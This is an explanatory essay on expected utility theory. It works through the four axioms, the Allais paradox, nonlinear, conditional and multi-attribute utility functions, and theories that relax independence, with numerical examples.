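# Expected utility and complex goals: conditional and nonlinear utility functions, transitivity and determinism

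## What it means to maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory describes how to choose when the results are uncertain. An agent (anything that chooses, usually a person) who follows it gives each possible result a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each result by the probability of that result under the option, then adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility, and the agent takes the option with the highest one.

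The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rivals to expected utility theory, describes the theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, which is roughly the rationality of choosing means to ends one already has. The theory sets a standard for how people ought to choose. It often fails to predict what they do, but whether they ought to choose differently is a separate question. Some critics also reject the standard, and the survey groups their objections into those based on infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

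The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, and assigns a utility of 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to being wet and 10 to being dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella guarantees her 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it would give her 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. She ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the gaps between the utilities must carry information that the ranking lacks. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1944 that this information comes from preferences between gambles.

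### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, as detailed as the agent's concerns require. For someone packing for a trip, "I have a bathing suit" is not detailed enough, because a bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts. The outcome has to include the place, as in "I have a bathing suit at the beach". *Why you must maximize expected utility* (Benya, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, defines an outcome as what is left of a complete description of the world, past, present and future, after removing everything that doesn't matter to the agent's final values. This removes most facts, such as which way the atoms in the sun are oriented, but any kind of fact can be part of an outcome if it matters to those values.

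A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 25 per cent chance of one outcome and a 75 per cent chance of another. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The agent has preferences over lotteries, and A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the agent is indifferent between them. If only the first holds, the agent strictly prefers A.

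### The four axioms

**Completeness** requires that for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. An investor can usually rank two similar portfolios. The requirement is less obvious when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, defend the axiom by arguing that agents have to act, and that doing nothing is often an action too. This argument is sufficient if a preference is just a disposition to choose. But if a preference is a judgement that one option is better, an agent can choose without having made that judgement, so many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without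 violating the other axioms.

**Transitivity** requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A buyer who finds the Ford at least as good as the Fiat, and the Fiat at least as good as the Skoda, must find the Ford at least as good as the Skoda. A buyer could break this rule by judging the first pair on speed, the second on safety and the third on looks. The usual defence of transitivity, the money pump argument, is that a trader could repeatedly take money from someone with circular preferences.

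**Continuity.** If A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Many people say they would refuse any chance of death for $10, which would violate continuity. But the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

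Benya doubts that rationality requires continuity, and accepts the axiom mainly because it makes so little practical difference. *VNM expected utility theory* (Academian, 2010) explains why the difference is small. Melvin Hausner showed in 1952 that without the axiom, an agent has a list of utility functions in order of priority, and consults the second only when two options tie exactly on the first. An example is someone who wouldn't give up even a tiny chance of immortality to get green socks instead of red ones. Exact ties on the first function are rare, so this person will almost always act like an ordinary maximiser of that function alone.

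**Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. In symbols, for any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Benya illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. A correct call of heads pays $10,000, a correct call of tails pays $100, and a wrong call pays $1. Anyone who likes money calls heads. Now add a 3 per cent chance that the organiser has to cancel and give the player a book as consolation. The call does not affect whether the player gets the book, so the player should still call heads.

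Independence is the axiom people are best known for violating, even though it sounds hard to deny when stated this way. In a version of the problem the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the player chooses first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
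| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, so by independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 u($2400) to exceed 0.33 u($2500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires the reverse.

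One defence of such choosers is that the outcomes are described too coarsely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2400 may be worse than just getting nothing, and if the chooser minds the difference, the table wrongly treats two outcomes as one. Benya and Academian both make this kind of repair in another well-known case, in which a parent is indifferent about which of two children gets the family car but would rather toss a coin for it. If "my daughter got the car by a fair toss" and "my daughter got the car because I picked her" count as different outcomes, the parent breaks no axiom. Academian warns that the repair has a drawback, since the theorem assumes that the agent does not care where the probabilities come from.

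### The theorem, and where the numbers come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, one real number for each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. For a lottery L that gives outcomes o₁ to oₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ).

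Expected utility also requires an agent to value a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries the same as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. Poole and Mackworth call this "no fun in gambling". If an agent enjoys the suspense of a second draw, the descriptions of the outcomes must include that suspense.

The proof shows what a utility is. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent is not indifferent among all of them. The proof assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any other outcome, continuity guarantees that there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best outcome in that gamble.

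The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff gets a utility of 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. She can have Bangkok for certain or take a gamble that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between the two options when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

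Suppose a travel agent offers to swap her certain trip to Bangkok for a mystery ticket with a 30 per cent chance of Cardiff, 50 per cent of Bangkok and 20 per cent of Amsterdam. By independence, she can replace the Bangkok part of the ticket with the gamble she finds equally good, a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 25 per cent chance of Amsterdam. The ticket then leads only to Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.675. A certain trip to Bangkok is as good to her as a 0.75 chance of Cardiff, so she should keep it. The ticket's expected utility is also 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.675. The general proof follows the same steps. The decision-maker replaces every outcome with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, combines the nested gambles in each lottery into one, and prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome.

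### What the numbers mean

The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was arbitrary. If Cardiff gets 5 and Amsterdam 1 instead, Bangkok gets 4, three quarters of the way up. The mystery ticket then scores 3.7, so Bangkok is still the better choice. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding any constant leaves all the preferences unchanged, and two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries differ only in this way, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So a negative utility does not in itself mean that an outcome is bad, and it makes no sense to ask whether Cardiff is "five times as good" as Amsterdam.

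A change of scale preserves the ratio between two gaps in utility, which explains why the two sets of numbers in the umbrella example lead to different choices. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, being dry but encumbered sits halfway between the other two results, so the walker would gamble between free hands and a soaking only if the chance of free hands were above 50 per cent. With 2, 4 and 8, it sits a third of the way up, and she needs a chance of only about 33 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 40 per cent chance, so she should take it in the first case and leave it in the second. The two sets of utilities therefore describe two different people, the second more willing to risk getting wet.

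Benya therefore takes these utilities to describe which trade-offs between probabilities an agent will accept, and not necessarily how good each outcome is. Academian adds that the numbers do not measure well-being, and that the theorem gives no way to add one agent's utilities to another's, because each agent's scale is arbitrary. Academian also cautions that an agent cannot sacrifice its own utility for someone else's benefit. If a woman gives her savings to a hospital, she is still acting on her own utility function, which includes her concern for the patients.

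The theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, and leaves open how the agent arrives at its choices. The traveller may never have heard of expected utility, and may choose by habit or follow a list of instructions a friend wrote for her, but the theorem still applies if her preferences obey the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "Reality Condition" for the further claim that an agent who can be represented as having this utility function really has it, and reports that several philosophers reject this claim. They object that preferences that fit an expected utility maximiser with coherent beliefs also fit an agent with incoherent beliefs who follows some other rule. A defender can consistently reply that having a utility function just is having the matching preferences, but then gives up any claim about the agent's internal workings and has to explain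 why the expected utility description is more useful than the others.

### Linear in what?

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. Raising the traveller's chance of Cardiff rather than Amsterdam from 10 to 20 per cent adds 0.1 to her expected utility, and so does raising it from 80 to 90. The formula sums over alternative outcomes, only one of which will happen, and not over the ingredients of a single outcome.

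Maximising expected utility does not restrict how utility depends on what an outcome contains. Poole and Mackworth ask whether their students would rather have $1,000,000 or an even chance of $2,000,000 and nothing. Both options have an expected value of $1,000,000, but someone can prefer the certain million without breaking any axiom. Their utility for $1,000,000 is then greater than the average of their utilities for $2,000,000 and nothing. Poole and Mackworth later introduce additively separable utility functions, which add up a separate term for each feature of the outcome, as a special case that needs strong assumptions of its own.

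Because the theorem is an "if and only if", it allows a wide range of preferences. An agent who assigns any number to each outcome and maximises the expected value of those numbers satisfies all four axioms. With a thousand outcomes, the choice of scale fixes two of the numbers, and the other 998 can take any values, depending on the agent's preferences.

Readers often infer three things about an expected utility maximiser that the axioms do not state. The first is that its goal must be simple, because a single number seems to require a single thing to count, such as money or paperclips. The second is that its goal must be linear and unconditional, so that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good, whatever else is the case. The third is that its behaviour must be quasi-deterministic, because an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility should, ties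 aside, do the same thing every time it faces the same situation. Each inference needs testing to see whether it follows from the axioms or depends on a further assumption about the agent or its surroundings.

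## Nonlinear utility: several values in one number

People who infer "one simple goal" from "one number" usually compare how much utility each goal yields for the same resources. Suppose an agent cares about pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge. Its utility function puts all three on one scale, where a unit of utility from a kitten counts as much as a unit from a theorem. If kittens yield the most utility for the resources used, the agent should apparently put everything into kittens and neglect its other values. It could assign kittens less utility once they began to displace those values, but that would mean changing its utility function partway through, which looks inconsistent.

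For some utility functions this is exactly right. Let p, k and m be the numbers of pleasures, kittens and pieces of mathematics the agent ends up with, and let its utility be

u = 100p + 50k + 25m.

A pleasure costs $10, a kitten $1 and a piece of mathematics $20, and the agent has $120. Each dollar buys 10 units of utility if spent on pleasures, 50 if spent on kittens and 1.25 if spent on mathematics. These rates stay the same however much the agent has already bought, so it buys 120 kittens and nothing else, even though it values one pleasure as much as two kittens.

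Suppose the agent has the utility function u = p³k²m instead, with the same prices and budget. One per cent more pleasures raises this utility by about 3 per cent, one per cent more kittens by about 2 per cent, and one per cent more mathematics by 1 per cent. The agent does best by dividing its money in the same proportions, 3 to 2 to 1. It buys 6 pleasures for $60, 40 kittens for $40 and 1 piece of mathematics for $20. If it had spent the whole budget on 120 kittens, its utility would be zero, because it would have no pleasures or mathematics.

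Suppose the price of a kitten then falls to 10 cents. The first agent buys 1,200 kittens. The second still spends $40 on them, so it gets 400 kittens and keeps its 6 pleasures and its mathematics. The second agent never has to lower the value it places on kittens or revise its function, because the function already gives the value of a kitten for whatever else the agent has.

### Why some agents mix

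With a linear utility function, the agent always trades one good for another at the same rate. It gives up a pleasure for anything more than two kittens, whether it has one kitten or a thousand. It spends its whole budget on whichever good gives the most utility per dollar, unless two goods tie exactly.

Diminishing returns break this pattern. If each extra kitten adds less utility than the one before, the agent buys kittens only until the next dollar would add more utility elsewhere. It ends up dividing its money so that the last dollar spent on each good adds the same utility. Similarly, people whose favorite dessert is ice cream don't eat it at every meal, and this is consistent with their preferences.

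It would be a mistake to conclude that values have to be multiplied together. Take the logarithm of the product and it becomes a sum:

u = 3 ln p + 2 ln k + ln m.

Each term depends on only one good and has diminishing returns. Because the logarithm rises whenever the product rises, both functions rank all risk-free bundles in the same order, and an agent with either function buys 6, 40 and 1. The first agent's problem came from the linear terms in its sum, not from adding them.

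The two functions still describe different agents, because they can disagree about gambles. Suppose the agent has 6 pleasures, 40 kittens and 1 piece of mathematics, and someone offers it a fair coin toss that would leave it with either 10 pleasures or 3 and change nothing else. Under the product, its present utility is 345,600 and the gamble's expected utility is 821,600, so it accepts. Under the sum of logarithms, its present utility is about 12.75 and the gamble's expected utility is about 12.48, so it refuses.

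The product is unusual because p³ rises more and more steeply. With kittens and mathematics held fixed, the agent gains more from its sixth pleasure than from its fifth, yet it still chooses a mixture because each good makes the others more valuable. The fewer kittens it has left, the more pleasures it needs in exchange for giving up another kitten. A mixture can therefore result from diminishing returns on each good or from goods raising each other's value. When the terms are simply added, only diminishing returns can produce one.

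Both functions behave badly at zero. The product treats 120 kittens and nothing else as no better than having nothing at all, and the logarithm of zero isn't a number. Adding 1 to each quantity before taking the logarithm cures this, and the cure has an interesting side effect. With

u = 3 ln(p + 1) + 2 ln(k + 1) + ln(m + 1)

and whole units only, the agent spends its $120 on 7 pleasures, 50 kittens and no mathematics. Even the first piece of mathematics is too poor a bargain at $20. If its budget doubles to $240, it buys 13 pleasures, 90 kittens and 1 piece of mathematics. So the original worry keeps a grain of truth: an agent with diminishing returns can leave one of its values unserved for a while because it is expensive. It still has the value, and acts on it once the cheaper ones have had their fill.

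The same reasoning applies to money and risk. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, describes a startup with a 20 per cent chance of returning ten times the investment and an 80 per cent chance of returning nothing, so an investor doubles her money on average. If her utility is linear in money, she invests everything she has, and if she does so ten times in a row, her chance of avoiding bankruptcy is about one in ten million. If her utility is instead the logarithm of her wealth, she maximises expected utility with a mixture, investing one ninth of her wealth each time and keeping the rest.

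### Thresholds, ceilings and increasing returns

An agent's utility might also be the smallest of several scores, so that it cares only about the value it is doing worst on. If it scores 10 for food, 1,000 for music and 1,500 for films, it puts all its effort into food until that score reaches 1,000. An observer who arrived during that period might conclude that the agent cared only about food.

A utility function can also set a threshold. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to any outcome with at least 5 pleasures, 10 kittens and 2 pieces of mathematics, and 0 to every other outcome. It spends $100 of its $120 and has no use for the remaining $20. Among gambles, it picks whichever has the best chance of meeting all three minimums, and it doesn't care how far the outcome exceeds them.

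Bounded utility has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. The main reasons for wanting a ceiling come from gambles with enormous prizes. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite. Diminishing returns can make the game's value to the player finite. If her utility is the logarithm of the prize, for example, the game is worth only as much to her as a certain $4. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem returns if the prizes double in utility instead of in dollars. A ceiling blocks that version too, because utility can't keep doubling.

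The ceiling also helps keep one value from crowding out the others, which can happen through long odds as easily as through low prices. Without a bound on the value of kittens, a one-in-a-million chance of enough kittens outweighs everything else the agent could do. If kittens can never contribute more than 10 units, the same chance adds at most 0.00001 units to expected utility. The drawback is that an agent near its ceiling hardly distinguishes a very good outcome from a far better one. Some philosophers would rather leave utility unbounded and treat very small probabilities as zero.

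Convex utility, where each extra unit adds more than the last, brings specialisation back. Let u = p² + k², and let both goods cost $1. With $120, an even split gives 60² + 60² = 7,200, while spending everything on one good gives 120² = 14,400. A linear agent with equal weights would be indifferent between these purchases, but the convex agent strictly prefers to spend everything on one good, though it doesn't care which. Such preferences need not be strange. Someone may well prefer playing the violin superbly to playing both violin and cello passably.

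Specialised behaviour is weak evidence of convex values, though. A company that makes only ball bearings, or a baker who makes only bread, has usually specialised because specialising makes them more productive. The baker can still value variety, since she sells the bread and spends the money on many different things.

The worry is strongest when an agent can change only a small part of what it cares about. Diminishing returns depend on the total, which a single donor barely changes. If there are a billion birds and someone values the number of living birds, saving 2,000 changes that number by 0.0002 per cent. The second 2,000 are worth almost as much to her as the first, so she should pay nearly ten times as much to save 20,000, provided the sum remains a small part of her wealth. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues found that people offered about $80 to save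 either number. A curved utility function for birds doesn't justify that answer, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. For the same reason, a donor who cares about many causes, and only about how well each goes overall, may do best to give her whole donation to one of them.

### Adding and multiplying attributes

Decision analysts, who help people with choices such as where to build an airport, need to know when they can build a utility function out of separate pieces. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard answers in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). They describe an outcome by its attributes, such as cost, noise and safety. For each attribute the analyst draws up a separate utility scale from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Call the agent's scores on two attributes x and y. The additive form is

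u = ax + by, with a + b = 1,

and it extends to more attributes by adding more terms. The scores can bend as much as the agent likes, so cost may show steep diminishing returns. The weights a and b say how much the full swing from worst to best matters on each attribute.

The additive form is correct only under what Keeney and Raiffa call additive independence. This condition requires the agent's ranking of gambles to depend only on each attribute's chances of reaching its various levels, not on which levels occur together. Two gambles on a coin toss can test it. In the first, heads gives the best level of both attributes and tails gives the worst of both. In the second, heads gives the best level of the first attribute and the worst of the second, and tails gives the reverse. Each attribute has an even chance of its best level in both gambles, so the agent must be indifferent between them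 if the condition holds.

Many reasonable people would fail this test. A good guitar and good guitar lessons are each of limited use without the other, so a beginner may prefer the toss that gives both or neither. With a car and a bus pass, people would probably prefer the toss that gives just one, because either is enough to get to work.

The multiplicative form allows for both cases. It rests on a weaker condition, utility independence: the agent's preferences between gambles on one attribute, with the other held fixed, must not depend on the level at which it is held. If this is true of each attribute, the utility function has the form

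u = ax + by + cxy, with c = 1 − a − b.

If the guitar and the lessons each have a weight of 0.3, c is 0.4. Having both is worth 1, having one is worth 0.3, and having neither is worth 0. The toss for both or neither then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the toss for one or the other has 0.3. If the car and the bus pass each have a weight of 0.8, c is −0.6, and the toss for one or the other has the higher expected utility, 0.8 compared with 0.5. When c is zero, the formula reduces to the additive one.

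With more than two attributes, the condition must hold for every group of attributes relative to the rest. The general formula is

1 + Ku = (1 + Ka₁x₁)(1 + Ka₂x₂) … (1 + Kaₙxₙ),

where the constant K is positive if the attributes support each other and negative if they can stand in for each other. If K is zero, the additive form takes its place.

The logarithmic agent passes the coin-toss test. The agent with the product p³k²m fails it but meets the weaker condition, utility independence, as long as it has some of everything. Halving its number of kittens divides the expected utility of every gamble on pleasures by four, which doesn't change how the agent ranks those gambles. Analysts like such conditions because they can then ask clients fewer questions, but the axioms of expected utility don't require clients to meet them. Someone who wants more sugar in her tea and less in her soup violates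 even utility independence, but she can still maximise expected utility.

### The nonlinearity the theory forbids

All the utility curves so far are functions of what outcomes contain. Expected utility must be linear in probabilities, but many people seem to respond to probabilities nonlinearly. A simpler variant of Allais's hundred-ticket problem, with only two prizes, shows this most clearly. The chooser again faces two separate decisions.

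| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: $3,000 for certain | B: 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Second choice | C: 25% chance of $3,000 | D: 20% chance of $4,000 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. In a study Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, students were given these choices with the sums in Israeli pounds. 80 per cent chose A, the certain amount, and 65 per cent chose D, the riskier option.

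To see the conflict, set the utility of getting nothing to 0. Preferring A to B requires

u($3,000) > 0.8 u($4,000).

Preferring D to C requires 0.2 u($4,000) > 0.25 u($3,000). Multiply both sides of that by 4 and it says

0.8 u($4,000) > u($3,000),

which is the reverse. As with the hundred tickets, no utilities fit both preferences, so no amount of diminishing returns on money will help. The second pair of options is just the first pair behind a 25 per cent chance of getting to play, and independence says that such a barrier, being the same for both, should make no difference.

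Theorists who don't want to redescribe the outcomes can take the preferences at face value and conclude that expected utility theory has the wrong account of risk. The theory can represent caution only through diminishing utility for the prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having none. The theory has to give both the same diminishing utility for coffee, which seems wrong for the second drinker.

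Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this way of representing caution also has absurd consequences for larger stakes. Suppose that, however rich she is, a woman would refuse a coin toss in which she loses $100 or wins $110. If she maximises expected utility and has diminishing returns, the value she puts on an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh for every $210 she gains. These falls compound, so after a gain of $21,000 another dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start, and all further gains together add next to nothing. She must therefore refuse any coin toss in which she could lose $1,000, however much she could win. Yet hardly anyone who refuses the small bet would also refuse a toss in which they lose $1,000 or win a billion dollars.

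### Three ways to relax independence

The economists Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed weighted utility in 1979. Each outcome gets a positive weight w as well as a utility u, and the agent ranks lotteries by

W = (p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ).

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that getting nothing has a weight of 2 and the two prizes have a weight of 1, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.7 for $3,000 and 1 for $4,000. A is then worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, so the agent chooses the certain $3,000. In the second choice, C is worth 0.175/1.75 = 0.1 and D is worth 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, so the agent chooses D. The extra weight lowers B's value by raising the influence of getting nothing from 20 to 33 per cent, but it doesn't affect A, which has no such outcome. In the second choice, it lowers the value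 of both options by similar proportions.

In 1982, the economist Mark Machina found that most of the usual theory survives without independence if preferences are smooth, meaning that a lottery's value changes gradually, without kinks, as its probabilities change. Just as a smooth curve looks straight from close up, an agent with smooth preferences ranks small changes to any given lottery almost as an expected utility maximiser would, using a "local" utility function specific to that lottery. If all of its local functions show diminishing returns, the agent is averse to risk everywhere, as in the standard theory.

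The weighted-utility agent has different local utility functions near different gambles. On a scale where nothing has utility 0 and $4,000 has utility 1, its local utility for $3,000 is about 0.82 near the certain $3,000 and about 0.73 near the 25 per cent chance of $3,000. An expected utility maximiser has a single utility for $3,000, so it would take the safer option in both choices if that utility were above 0.8, and the riskier one in both if it were below. The weighted-utility agent's figure is above 0.8 when its prospects are good and below 0.8 when they are poor. Machina suggested that people generally become more cautious as their prospects improve, which would explain Allais's results and several similar ones.

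The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility, most fully in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), as a theory of how people may rationally choose. Her agent has utilities and probabilities of the normal kind, and also a risk function r, which says how much an improvement counts when the agent has only some probability of getting it. For a gamble with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, where y has probability p, the value is

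u(x) + r(p)(u(y) − u(x)).

With more outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst one and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next best, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious agent has a convex r, so a 50 per cent chance of an improvement counts for less than half as much as a certain one. The agent still believes the chance is 50 per cent, but it cares more about what happens if things go badly.

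If r(p) = (p + p²)/2, then r(0.5) = 0.375. The coffee drinker, who enjoys every cup equally, values the toss between two cups and none at 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 cups, so she takes the certain one while her utility for coffee stays linear. The same function fits the Allais choices if $3,000 has a utility of 0.75 and $4,000 a utility of 1, since A is then worth 0.75 against 0.72 for B, and D is worth 0.12 against about 0.117 for C. The square, r(p) = p², is also convex and fits the version of the problem with a hundred numbered tickets, but it fails on this one because 0.8² equals 0.2²/0.25², so the contradiction reappears.

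### Changing one's mind halfway

The most common objection to all such theories is that people who drop independence will make plans and then abandon them. For example, the second Allais choice can be written as a two-stage game. In the first stage, the player has a 75 per cent chance of leaving with nothing. Otherwise, she goes on to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Before the game starts, planning to take the certain money is equivalent to C and planning to gamble is equivalent to D, so she plans to gamble. If she reaches the second stage, she faces A and B, and now prefers the $3,000.

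A trader can profit from this. He gives her a ticket for C, and she pays him a dollar to exchange it for D. If she survives the first stage, she pays another dollar to exchange her gamble for the certain $3,000. She finishes with $2,998 if she survives and loses $1 if she doesn't. If she had kept the first ticket, she would have finished with $3,000 or nothing, which is better in either case.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a chooser myopic if she overlooks her own later decisions and sophisticated if she takes them into account. A sophisticated player sees that she would undo the first exchange, so she refuses to pay for it. But she would pay a dollar to someone who could hold her to the gamble, even though she could have the same gamble for free by sticking to her plan. She would also rather choose before finding out whether she has survived the first stage, because knowing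 would lead her to make a choice she now disapproves of. Avoiding free and relevant information seems to be a problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as a separate objection to theories without independence.

Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen reply that the player need not change her mind. The argument assumes that she will choose at the second stage as if the first had never happened. But someone who rejects independence cares about the whole gamble, including first-stage outcomes that could have happened but didn't, so she can keep to her plan and take the risk. Machina's example is a mother with a treat for one of her two children, Abbie and Ben. Like the parent with the family car, she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abbie wins the toss. Ben could argue that his mother should toss again, because she still has the treat and, an hour ago, she preferred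 tossing a coin to giving it to Abbie. She would be right to refuse because he has already had his chance.

This answer deals with the trader, who gets no second dollar from a player who keeps to her plan. It is more convincing for the mother than for the gambler, because fairness gives the mother a reason to care about a toss that is over, while it's less obvious why the gambler should care about a danger that has passed. Anyone who accepts the answer in both cases must also accept that two people with the same tastes, money and options may rationally choose differently because one of them faced a risk earlier.

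## Goals with conditions: utility functions that say "if"

Someone who wants more sugar in her tea and less in her soup has a conditional preference. Her preference over one attribute of the outcome, the amount of sugar, depends on another, the kind of dish. Most everyday goals have conditions like this. Expected utility theory allows such goals, though some readers think it excludes them because they assume a utility function must give sugar the same value in every dish.

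A traveller can carry an umbrella or a pair of sunglasses, but not both. She wants the umbrella if it rains and the sunglasses if it doesn't. The description of an outcome has to include both the weather and what she is carrying, so there are four outcomes.

| | Umbrella | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Dry | 0 | 1 |

This table is her whole utility function. It assigns one number to each outcome, which is all the theory requires. If she puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent, the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 and the sunglasses 0.7, so she takes the sunglasses. She takes the umbrella if she puts the chance of rain above 50 per cent.

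Indicator variables, which equal 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, turn the table into a formula. Let r be 1 if it rains and m be 1 if she carries the umbrella. Then

u = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m).

The first product equals 1 only when it rains and she has the umbrella, and the second only when it is dry and she has the sunglasses. Multiplying out gives u = 1 − r − m + 2rm, where the last term expresses the "if" because it depends on both attributes at once. The same method works for any finite list of conditions. The utility function is a sum with one term for each combination of circumstances, and each term is a product of indicators multiplied by that combination's utility. A condition can concern anything the outcome's description includes, even what happened earlier or, more controversially, which other options were available.

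Conditions can also differ in strength. The first traveller doesn't care about the weather for its own sake, but a second traveller likes dry days.

| | Umbrella | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 6 | 0 |
| Dry | 7 | 10 |

She too wants the umbrella if it rains and the sunglasses otherwise. But being caught in the rain without an umbrella lowers her utility by 6 units, and carrying one when it stays dry lowers it by only 3, so she takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third.

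### Testing for additivity

An additively separable function would have one term for the weather and another for what the traveller carries. The coin toss that separated the guitar and its lessons from the car and the bus pass shows whether such a function could represent her. One gamble gives her an even chance of the two matched cells, rain with the umbrella and dry weather with the sunglasses. Another gives an even chance of the two mismatched cells. Both gambles have a 50 per cent chance of rain and a 50 per cent chance of the umbrella. If her utility were f(weather) + g(item), both would have the expected utility

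½ [f(rain) + f(dry) + g(umbrella) + g(sunglasses)],

and she would be indifferent between them. In fact the first traveller gets 1 from the matched gamble and 0 from the mismatched one, and the second gets 8 and 3.5. Neither function is additively separable.

Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, run a similar test on an agent that assigns a utility of 5 to having both health and wealth, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the agent instead has an even chance of having both or neither, the expected utility is 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are still one half each.

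This agent fails the test, but it always prefers good health to bad. Its utility is w + (2 + 2w)h, where h is health and w is wealth, so wealth raises the value of health from 2 to 4. The first traveller's utility is (1 − r) + (2r − 1)m. The multiplier on m is 1 in the rain and −1 in dry weather, so the weather reverses her preference. She therefore fails even the weaker condition of utility independence, which requires this multiplier to stay positive.

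Both travellers still satisfy all four axioms, because each ranks lotteries by the average of a fixed set of numbers.

### Two kinds of independence

The travellers can seem to violate the independence axiom, which requires an agent to ignore whatever two options have in common. If it is raining, it is raining whichever item a traveller carries, so the rain seems to be common to both options. On that reading, she should ignore the rain and prefer the same item, umbrella or sunglasses, in all weathers.

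The mistake is to treat rain, which happens together with the umbrella, as if it happened instead of the umbrella. The independence axiom covers cases where two lotteries are each mixed with the same third lottery, and whoever gets the third lottery gets neither of the others. A chance that the airline cancels her trip gives her no reason to choose differently, just like the chance that the organiser cancels the coin bet. But rain is part of the same outcome as the umbrella, and the axiom does not restrict how the parts of one outcome affect each other's value.

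According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on this distinction when they argued that the alternatives in a lottery cannot complement each other, because only one of them can occur. A left shoe is more valuable to someone who has the matching right shoe. But if a coin toss gives her a left shoe on heads and a right shoe on tails, she never gets a pair, so the fact that the shoes go together adds nothing to the gamble's value. HET Website's *The Early Debates* makes the same point about someone who prefers a ticket to Paris over a ticket to London. Vouchers for London theatres would make the London ticket more attractive if they came with it, but they give her no reason to change her mind if she might win them instead of a ticket.

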